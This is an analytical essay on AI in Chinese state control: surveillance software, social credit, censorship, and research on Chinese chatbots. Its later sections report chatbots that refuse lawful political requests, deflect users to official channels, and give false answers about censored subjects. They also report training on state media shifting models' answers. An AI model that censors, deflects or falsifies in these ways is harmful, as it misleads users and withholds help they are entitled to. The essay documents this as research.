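| Town government in Shanghai's Pudong district | Raise an alarm when crowds gather | Tender (2023), won by Baidu |
| Prosecutors in Shanghai | Advise on arrest, bail and suspended sentences | In use since 2019 |
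| Prosecutors in Anhui | Review files on theft, injury and driving offences | Launched in April 2025 |
| Prosecutors in Jiangsu | Upgrade existing case software | Tender (December 2024) |
| Judges in Shenzhen | Draft judgments | In use for civil and commercial cases; extension to all cases planned |
| Panyu Prison, Guangzhou | Recognise faces at roll-call and flag angry prisoners | In use |
| Prisons in Fujian | Profile prisoners with DeepSeek and forecast trends | Under construction (March 2025) |

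The best evidence concerns the 206 System, software used by Shanghai prosecutors, because two academics studied it from inside. They found its recommendations on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defendants learned what the system recommended, but not how it reached that recommendation or how accurate it was.

Shanghai's prosecutors have also been adding language models since 2023. A prosecutor who disagrees with a model's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and complete an approval form. Ryan and colleagues write that early versions of the IJOP misidentified people, but that police had orders to follow it without question. Both rules make it harder for officials to correct the software's mistakes.

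This may change the outcome of trials less than it seems. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so most defendants had little chance of acquittal even without software. Ryan and colleagues accept that AI increases the existing dangers of the Chinese justice system without clearly creating new ones. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered all courts to develop an AI system by 2025. It says that AI will only ever assist judges.

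### Language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

The IJOP recorded the time and length of Ms. T's foreign calls, but her entry contains nothing about what she and her sister said. In Schneier's terms, this was surveillance and not yet spying. To spy on Uyghurs on a large scale, the state would need models that understand Uyghur.

Ryan and colleagues find that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle the country's minority languages badly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little reason to spend money on a model for them. Some still advertise for human censors who can read Uyghur or Tibetan.

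The state is therefore paying for the work itself. In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory says it will build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to track topics and sentiment online, give early warning and support decisions. In Tibet, the city of Lhasa announced a project in June 2025 to promote Tibetan-language models, partly in the name of "long-term stability". Three months later, the regional branch of China Mobile put out a tender to move a Tibetan model to new servers, so at least one such model already exists.

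Ryan and colleagues say the government is already testing some of this technology. However, their examples are of research, funding and tenders, and they describe no case in which police acted on a model's analysis of a message in one of these languages. A model trained on the small amount of text available in a minority language would probably make more mistakes than one trained on Chinese text.

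Such a model might have little to analyse within Xinjiang, because many people there have stopped writing anything they would mind an official seeing. Uyghurs abroad can write more freely, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. The Beijing laboratory also plans to collect and analyse posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment.

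## Facial recognition and social credit in Chinese cities

The authorities in Xinjiang used surveillance to detain very large numbers of people. In the rest of China, the police mostly try to stop protests from starting or spreading, and local forces buy face recognition from private companies to help them. The finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts, so economists can study, as nobody did for the Stasi, whether places that buy more surveillance technology go on to have less unrest.

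### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined two sets of records. For unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software builds from news reports around the world, which recorded 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The state controls the Chinese press, so some events must be missing. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, are very similar.

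Researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police forces or other security agencies bought from companies that make face recognition. One police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, which usually consists of a city and the counties around it. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. A standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, so a rise of that size is a serious outbreak. The increase in purchases was roughly 0.7 of a contract, when the average prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter. Purchases had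 barely risen before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income, population and tax revenue, and then used the weather as a natural experiment. A storm may keep protesters at home and a flood may make people desperate, but a police department's budget doesn't affect the weather. They used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 daily weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind speed, best predicted unrest. Weather matters little on a day when nobody plans to protest, so the program also factored in whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.

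Counting only the unrest that these weather conditions predicted gives a larger effect on purchases, 0.38 of a standard deviation. But part of the calculation divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different divisions was 0.24. The weather test therefore supports the simpler estimate of 0.20, though it gives little reason to think the true effect is much larger.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

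Finding out whether the technology worked is harder. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, since some kinds of weather usually go with unrest. If facial recognition helps the police, the same weather should lead to less unrest in cities where the police have already bought much more of the technology.

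Favourable weather raised unrest less where the police had more face recognition technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 of a standard deviation. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of the technology, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which is another reason to distrust camera counts as a measure of control.

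The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 per cent margin of error from about zero to about a half, although the result is somewhat clearer when the calculation adjusts for population. A more basic limitation is that police chose when to buy the technology, so the purchases were not accidental like the weather. A police chief who orders face recognition after a riot may also recruit informers or visit known organisers, and those measures could account for some of the estimated effect.

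Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. Face recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result is not simply due to local governments liking new technology. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and adjusting for police recruitment hardly changed it. These checks make it more likely that the technology itself reduced unrest, but they can't rule out an effect from other police work that doesn't show up in recruitment figures.

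The study also offers some of the best evidence that automation saves labour, although people still have to read what the software produces. Police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

None of this concerns opinion, and the data can't show whether the police deterred people, arrested organisers in advance or broke up gatherings before a journalist noticed them.

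### What the companies gained

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first government contract from a security agency just after a quarter of above-median unrest. Over the next two years, these companies registered about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest.

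One likely reason is that a company working for the police may get access to far more video of faces than it could collect itself, and it can use what it learns in products for other customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that whether China can overtake the United States in AI will depend on whether this advantage outweighs the harm that censorship and control do to creative research.

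Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases lead to better products, and better products help the government prevent unrest. Each link has its own uncertainty. In restive places, a security contract was followed by about ten more new products than a contract from another public body, but the difference falls to about four, and could be zero, after adjusting for company size and contract value. Most of the new products were small improvements, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that face recognition contributes to the Chinese state's power to coerce people but is not the main reason for the state's stability.

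### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed covid restrictions for trapping them. Within days, crowds gathered in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities full of cameras. Many held up blank sheets of paper to express their anger without a slogan the police could object to. According to Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, these were some of the most widespread and openly political protests since 1989.

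They do not refute *AI-tocracy*, which estimates an average effect on mostly local events up to 2020. A technology that prevents a quarter of the unrest linked to favourable weather can still fail when people all over the country share a grievance. Kuran's threshold model gives another reason it can fail. A camera can identify everyone in a crowd of thousands, but each person may reasonably think that the police will not punish them all.

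The technology was more useful to the police after the protests than during them. A man Deccan Herald calls Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles to a Sunday protest in Beijing, and changed his jacket in the bushes when he thought plain-clothes officers were following him. The police rang him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, though he had not told them his address. Small boxes that imitate a mobile phone mast connect to every phone that passes and record its details. Another protester, Wang, had taken off his mask for a while. Two days later, an officer rang to say that face recognition had identified him and that there would be no second chance.

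Police methods differed between cities. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to have used very advanced methods, while those elsewhere relied on camera footage and face recognition (Channels TV, 2022). She thought the Beijing police might also have used location data from covid health codes. *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022) reports that officers in Shanghai and other large cities stopped people at random to check their phones. The police also used informants.

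Tracing people after a protest is much easier than predicting who will join one. Suppose 2,000 phones connect to the boxes near a square during a demonstration, and 800 of them belong to protesters. Two in every five people on the list took part, and finding them required no forecasting. The other 1,200 are residents and passers-by. Biometric Update's *Surveillance states* reports that the police tracked down bystanders as well as demonstrators.

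Zhang said the visit had left him terrified and predicted that people would leave the streets. The protests did stop, but on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions that had caused them. The fear and the change of policy came at almost the same time, so the end of the protests isn't evidence of how much the tracing contributed.

### Do rulers learn more or less?

Much of the debate about whether AI strengthens dictatorships concerns what rulers know about their citizens. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts with a ruler who does not know which citizens oppose him. He has to keep everyone content, for example by spending on services for the whole population. Surveillance lets him find his committed opponents and repress only them.

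This would be bad even for people who never oppose the government. In an invented example, a county has 100,000 residents, of whom 500 would organise a revolt, but the government doesn't know which 500. It keeps the peace by giving every resident a benefit worth 100 yuan, at a total cost of 10 million yuan. If software can identify the 500, and the police can watch and arrest them for 2 million yuan, the government can cancel the benefit and save 8 million. The other 99,500 residents then lose their benefit because the government no longer needs to pay everyone to prevent a revolt.

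Xu tested the theory by comparing how Chinese counties changed after acquiring digital surveillance systems with how counties without them changed over the same period. After the systems arrived, counties spent more on security, arrested more political activists and provided less in public services. This is what the theory predicts, although counties that expected trouble may have bought the systems sooner and would have made more arrests anyway.

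The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes AI less useful. A model needs examples of dissent to learn to recognise it. In a repressive country, people avoid writing what they think and censors delete much of what they do write, so such examples are scarce and unusual. A model trained on what remains will miss opponents who have learned to sound like everyone else. Yang called this a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution discussed in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

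Yang tested the argument with data on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression had shaped the training data, the less accurately a model identified posts to censor. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people spoke more openly than they had in the training data. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but material from freer countries helped. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, he and a co-author argue that data from democracies can improve AI that other governments use for repression.

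His results are compatible with those of *AI-tocracy* because the two studies concern different tasks. People can hide their opinions by writing something else, but doing so doesn't change their faces. Repression should therefore reduce accuracy much more in a model that infers beliefs from words than in one that matches faces to identity photographs.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a broader argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, focusing more on how a model can mislead a ruler than on what it misses. Frightened citizens and ambitious officials supply misleading data, and a model trained on it reproduces the errors, which then look like objective findings. The ruler acts on them, and officials report that the policy worked. Elections, courts and a free press can interrupt this process in a democracy, but a dictator has few such checks.

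Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems, because rulers have long known that fear keeps information from them. The false answers that officials in Xinjiang typed into the policing platform fit what Farrell, Newman and Wallace describe. But nobody has tested their larger claim, that AI leaves a dictator with a worse picture of the country than his officials' reports would. Testing it would require a record of what leaders believed before and after they adopted the technology, which governments do not publish.

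Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe another problem, which would remain even with honest data. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people and create new grievances, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think a government will keep alternating between low and high thresholds, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". But perfection is a high standard, and a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

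Their main example is the health code, an app whose green, yellow or red code determined whether a person could travel during the pandemic. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings and planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, but their codes turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Because the officials did this on purpose, it is a poor example of statistical error. It is better evidence about state command, because local officials had taken over a national health measure for their own ends and the central government had to deal with the resulting anger.

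### What the social credit system consists of

China has no national score that cameras and algorithms raise or lower according to how each citizen behaves, although many people outside the country believe it does. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020, and officials have used the name for several separate projects. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes a planned nationwide system that would assess every person's conduct, and compares it to Orwell's novel. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) still mentions social credit as an example of large amounts of data used for "behavioral scoring".

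| Part | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | People and companies that can obey a court judgment but have not | Stops them from buying plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets and some luxuries |
| Company records | Registered businesses | Links licences, fines and violations to one identity number |
| City pilots | Residents of some cities and towns | Add or subtract points, mainly in return for small benefits |

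Foreign journalists often mistook Sesame Credit, a private rating scheme, for the government's social credit system. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched the scheme in 2015. It gave customers who chose to join a score between 350 and 950, and those with high scores could rent a bicycle or book a hotel without a deposit. In 2017 the central bank decided not to license it as a credit bureau.

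The court blacklist has the most serious effects on individuals. China's Supreme People's Court introduced it in 2013 because so many people who lost lawsuits did not pay. The *Financial Times* reported that about 8.5 million people were on it by the end of 2023, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The blacklist requires no prediction and hardly any AI. A court enters a person's identity number, and the airline's booking system blocks ticket sales under that number.

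Most of the social credit system's rules concern companies. Since 2015, each newly registered business has received an 18-digit number, and government departments publish its licences and penalties under it. A commercial database that draws on this public register helped Beraja and colleagues find the face-recognition companies they studied. A supplier with a record of unsafe food may face more inspections or lose the chance to bid for government work, much as it might in other countries.

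### Points in Rongcheng

The popular picture of social credit is most accurate in a few cities, above all Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018 that each adult resident in the city's pilot started with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic fine and gained 30 for a city award for a heroic act. The total determined each person's grade, and those with the best grades paid less for heating and could borrow public bicycles without a deposit.

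People collected most of the information used for social credit. Government departments submitted records of fines and awards, and in the villages, residents appointed by the authorities recorded their neighbours' good and bad deeds. This resembled the Stasi's use of informers more than it did machine learning, although it was public and dealt mostly with trivial matters.

Rongcheng's social credit system could still punish speech. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that one resident had lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters online about a medical dispute. Under rules that the city later overhauled, the penalty for spreading "harmful" information on social media was 50 points. A local government that decides what counts as harmful can use such a rule against a critic, even if the score affects little more than the heating bill.

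Nobody has shown convincingly how much social credit changes behaviour. The government's credit information centre reported that in 2018, people on blacklists were refused plane tickets 17.5 million times and train tickets 5.5 million times. These figures count attempts, so one person can be counted many times. The centre also said that 3.51 million people and companies had paid debts, taxes or fines because of the system. Some of them would have paid anyway, and without a control group we can't tell how many. But a travel ban plausibly makes people pay, since it is a clear penalty that ends once they have paid.

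The evidence from Rongcheng is mostly anecdotal. One resident told *Foreign Policy* that drivers now stopped at pedestrian crossings, at first because they worried about losing points and later because they had got used to it. Russell expected this kind of obedience from such schemes, and at a pedestrian crossing it does no harm.

### A system without a general law

Since 2019 the central government has been restraining local officials who kept adding offences to their blacklists. That year its planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to restrict their legal rights. In December 2020, the State Council told departments that they needed a basis in law or national policy to record someone as untrustworthy. A year later, the government published national lists of the information departments could collect and the penalties they could impose.

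In November 2022, the planning agency published a draft law to govern the whole system. The law had not passed by March 2025, when the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued 23 further measures. These call for departments to share more records with each other and for easier ways to repair a bad record. Policy is moving away from citywide experiments in scoring everyone's morals and towards a more uniform set of lists, which would make central command easier.

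### What approval surveys measure

Social credit is popular in surveys of Chinese people. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users in 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 1 per cent disapproved and the rest were neutral. But only 7 per cent said they were part of a government pilot, while more than 80 per cent had used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit. Many respondents may therefore have been approving of commercial benefits, such as hotel bookings without a deposit, rather than government monitoring.

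In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether approval depends on ignorance, using an experiment with 750 students in three regions. Students who read about how the system could be used for repression supported it significantly less. Reading about how it maintains social order did not increase support, perhaps because the students had already heard that message many times. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, similarly describe digital control as largely hidden from the public and normalised by propaganda. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, argue that people weigh the risks and benefits of each measure, so their reaction depends on how intrusive it is and whether they know the state means to control them.

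Respondents may also be hiding their disapproval. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Suppose 1,000 people read three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, and the average is 1.8. Another 1,000 read the same three and a fourth, "I support the government", and the average is 2.4. The difference of 0.6 means about 60 per cent agree with the fourth statement.

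Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran two such experiments in China, published in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent, and even that may be too high, since some people may not have trusted the method. The questions were about the party, so it would be wrong to subtract the same 20 to 40 points from approval of social credit. Students in the experiment by Xu and colleagues were willing to express less support for social credit after reading about repression, which suggests that ignorance explains part of the high approval and that fear does not explain all of it.

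The list experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from joining anti-government protests. This effect would appear in Beraja and colleagues' data only as less unrest.

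## Censorship and state-shaped chatbots: evidence from China

The cameras and blacklists in Chinese cities affect what people do. Orwell's Goldstein said that to control what people think as well, a state also had to close every channel of communication except its own. East Germany never managed this, but China comes closer. Since 2003, a system of filters known as the Great Firewall has blocked many foreign websites in China, including, by 2017, nine of the world's twenty most popular news sites. People in China now also get information from chatbots, whose makers must follow the government's rules on content.

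### Students with an uncensored internet

People can get round the Great Firewall with a VPN. In 2015 the most expensive ones cost $25 a month, but only about 3 per cent of China's internet users regularly paid for such a tool. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment to find out whether more people would read foreign news if access cost nothing, and whether it would change their minds. (This is the economist David Yang, not Eddie Yang, who studied censorship data.)

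Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing. For comparison, they followed the 331 who already used a tool to get round the filters. They randomly assigned the rest to four groups.

| Group | Free access | Encouragement | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 185 |
| Encouragement only | No | Yes | 328 |
| Access only | Yes | No | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | Yes | Yes | 650 |

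Students with access could use one of the best tools on the market for reaching blocked websites for 18 months. The encouragement lasted four months, from December 2015 to March 2016. For the first two months, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. Over the next two months, they could take four short quizzes and win $2.50 each time by giving an answer found on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Chen and Yang could use the group that got encouragement without access to check whether the newsletters and quizzes influenced people who couldn't open the sites.

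Access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of the others spent any time on the blocked news sites.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main explanation, although students knew that the tool logged the foreign sites they visited. Many students used it to look at pornography, and a prize of $2.50 would be unlikely to persuade students to read a newspaper if they expected to be punished for it. A list experiment also found no sign that students were hiding their views. When asked directly, 68.9 per cent said they did not trust the central government, and the indirect method gave 69.7 per cent. Carter, Carter and Schick found a much larger gap in their list experiments on support for the Communist Party, so the students in Chen and Yang's study may have been unusually frank.

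Encouragement had a much larger effect. Students who had both access and encouragement began to read foreign news and were still reading more of it after the quizzes stopped. They came to trust foreign outlets more and were willing to pay more for access. When the free subscription ended in April 2017, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep it. Before reading foreign news, they had apparently underestimated its value to them.

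Reading it also changed their opinions. By the end of the experiment, more than a year after the last quiz, these students knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They were also less satisfied with the government and more likely to want changes to the country's institutions. More of them planned to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to take part in protests. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these outcomes combined. Access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a clear but moderate change.

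The students passed on little of what they had learned. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If each informed student had three roommates and told nobody else, a hundred such students would inform about 38 others. News keeps spreading on its own only if each informed person informs more than one other on average, and 0.38 is well below that.

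Chen and Yang used their results to simulate the effects of wider access among students. Censorship would still work if many more students got access without encouragement, because few would look for sensitive news. If every student also got the encouragement, enough would read such news to inform the whole student population. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Chen and Yang, 2019) has the same main findings. Yang told the American Economic Association that researchers had long thought of censorship only as a matter of supply, but that people also need to be told where to look.

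University students in Beijing are younger and better educated than most Chinese people, and the government has had years since 2017 to tighten its controls. The researchers also chose which newspaper to promote, so the results may depend on its quality. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that censorship affects opinion, because students were randomly assigned and the effects lasted well after the encouragement ended. The results support Orwell, because the filters kept out information that would have changed students' minds, and Huxley, because most students did not look for that information when the filters no longer stopped them. East Germans likewise used their access to western television mainly for entertainment.

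### What censors remove from social media

The Great Firewall filters access to foreign websites. On Chinese social media, companies delete posts under government orders. Until the 2010s, many observers assumed that they mainly deleted criticism of the government. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this by downloading millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checking which posts had disappeared.

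Censors were no more likely to remove posts that harshly criticised leaders and policies than other posts. They concentrated on posts of any political direction that could help people organise. They might leave up a post that called a local official corrupt, but would probably remove one that described a crowd outside his office.

Kuran's threshold model may explain why news of a crowd is more dangerous to a government than one more complaint. Complaints can be useful to a ruler, because they show which officials are dishonest and which policies have failed. This kind of censorship mainly controls behaviour. People can still hold, and even publish, a low opinion of the government, as long as they don't act on it together.

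### Content rules for chatbots

China extended its censorship system to chatbots in the summer of 2023 with its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies must use lawful training data and retrain models that produce illegal content.

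Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before the public can use it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported that 238 services registered in 2024. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity and data.

As with social media, the government leaves companies to work out how to comply and then checks the results. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI, enforcing rules on both training data and output. It reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies, including 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

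### Refusals and false answers

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who had earlier studied surveillance in Chinese counties, published a study in 2026 of how much this changes a chatbot's answers. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

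The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

| Model | Year | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% | 8–22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
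| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

Refusal rates varied greatly among the four Chinese models, but all of them refused far more often than any American model. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM made about as many serious errors as the American models, so some of the errors in Chinese models are probably ordinary mistakes.

Other errors look like censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall. Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt that he was a Japanese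 scientist.

Pan and Xu considered whether the gap might have an innocent explanation, such as Chinese models being trained on different text, having less funding or being designed for different customers. If different text were the main reason, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, because a model draws more heavily on English text when it answers in English. But the choice of language mattered much less than where the company was based. The gap was also much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, whereas a generally weak or cautious model should have done badly on those too.

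The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the government's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the Chinese models released later. This is some evidence that the rules caused the refusals, but it is weak because it comes from a single model, built by an academic group that may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove the rules were the cause.

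Only two of the nine models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from 2025, and the rest had largely fallen out of use by the time the study appeared. Pan and Xu also connected to the models directly, as a programmer would, instead of through the apps that most people use. In the apps, they sometimes saw a company close and delete a whole conversation, so the figures may understate the censorship ordinary users encounter.

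### The same request in Beijing and Washington

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) tests which political activities newer models refuse to help with. It uses 72 requests from an imaginary citizen who wants help with something lawful and peaceful. Each request has three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, making 216 in all. One version is set in China, one in a foreign democracy such as the United States, and one in invented places such as Kingsport and Fairhaven. Each model therefore serves as its own control, which removes the main difficulty of comparing companies.

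The four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about invented places. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

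Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted to do. Half the requests only expressed a view, as in a statement about a policy, while the other half involved organising people, as in a petition campaign. In each half, some requests supported the government and others opposed it. The Chinese models refused the following shares, averaged over all three settings:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
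|---|---|---|
| Expresses a view | 24% | 42% |
| Organises other people | 54% | 66% |

The models were more likely to refuse requests to organise support for the government than requests just to criticise it. King, Pan and Roberts would have predicted this, because people who have learned to gather in support of a government could later gather against it. A general reluctance to help organise anything explains only part of the effect, since organising raised refusals by 8 points on matched requests with no political content.

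The models were stricter than the censors whom King, Pan and Roberts studied, however, refusing 42 per cent of requests that only expressed criticism. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four completed the task, and those three correctly classified criticism as not involving organising in 95 per cent of cases.

The companies' incentives may explain the extra caution. Suppose a banned answer costs a company 10,000 yuan in fines and a needless refusal costs it 1 yuan in lost business. The company then saves money on average by refusing any question with more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing a banned answer, and that will include many harmless questions. The government would probably prefer some of this criticism to circulate, since it can learn from it. Liu and colleagues consider such precaution a possible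 cause, but they can't separate it from the effects of training data or general safety training.

American models showed a similar but much weaker pattern. They refused 23 per cent of requests about China and almost none about the other places, and they too were more reluctant to help people organise. Chinese regulation is unlikely to be the reason. American companies may have trained their models to be careful with requests that could endanger a user, and organising a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta. Some of the Chinese models' caution could have the same origin.

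In another test, Liu and colleagues compared how Chinese and American models responded to requests for help with abuses such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group. The gap between refusal rates for political requests and for equally harmful non-political ones did not differ reliably between the two groups. This does not contradict Pan and Xu, who mainly asked models for facts that the Chinese government suppresses. A model of any origin may reasonably refuse to help plan a coup, so a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence of censorship.

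When Liu and colleagues repeated the citizen's requests in Chinese, organising made just as much difference as in English, but the gap between China and other places shrank from about 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels, in 23 per cent of their Chinese answers, compared with 2 per cent of their English ones. Counting these answers as refusals widens the gap again, though not to its size in English. Anyone who counts only open refusals will therefore miss part of the control that Chinese speakers experience.

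### State media in the training data

Refusals depend on what a company lets its model say. A government can also influence models through their training text, including models made by companies it does not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Fortune* that regulators and researchers had spent the previous year warning about Chinese models, but that American ones may also be affected.

The main evidence is a set of six studies published in *Nature* in 2026 by a team that included Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues first collected Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a central government script and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas.

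In the first study, they looked for this text in CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages that other researchers had compiled for training language models. They counted a page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied the same source. Of about 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) matched.

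There were 41 times as many matched documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but only original Wikipedia pages. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. The state's share was much higher on the subjects that mattered most to it. Between 3 and 24 per cent of documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the name.

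Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a company that excluded official websites from its training data would still train on most of the text.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested their models indirectly. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether its continuation closely matched the other ten. Depending on the model, this happened for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model could hardly reproduce so many words unless the phrases were in its training data.

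The third study was an experiment. The researchers took Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles scripted by the state
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects and dates
- ordinary web pages without state-coordinated text

They then asked each copy about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of the original model. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80 per cent of comparisons, when about half would be expected if the training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

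The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy whose socialist system fully reflected the will of the people. The slant also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share some characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

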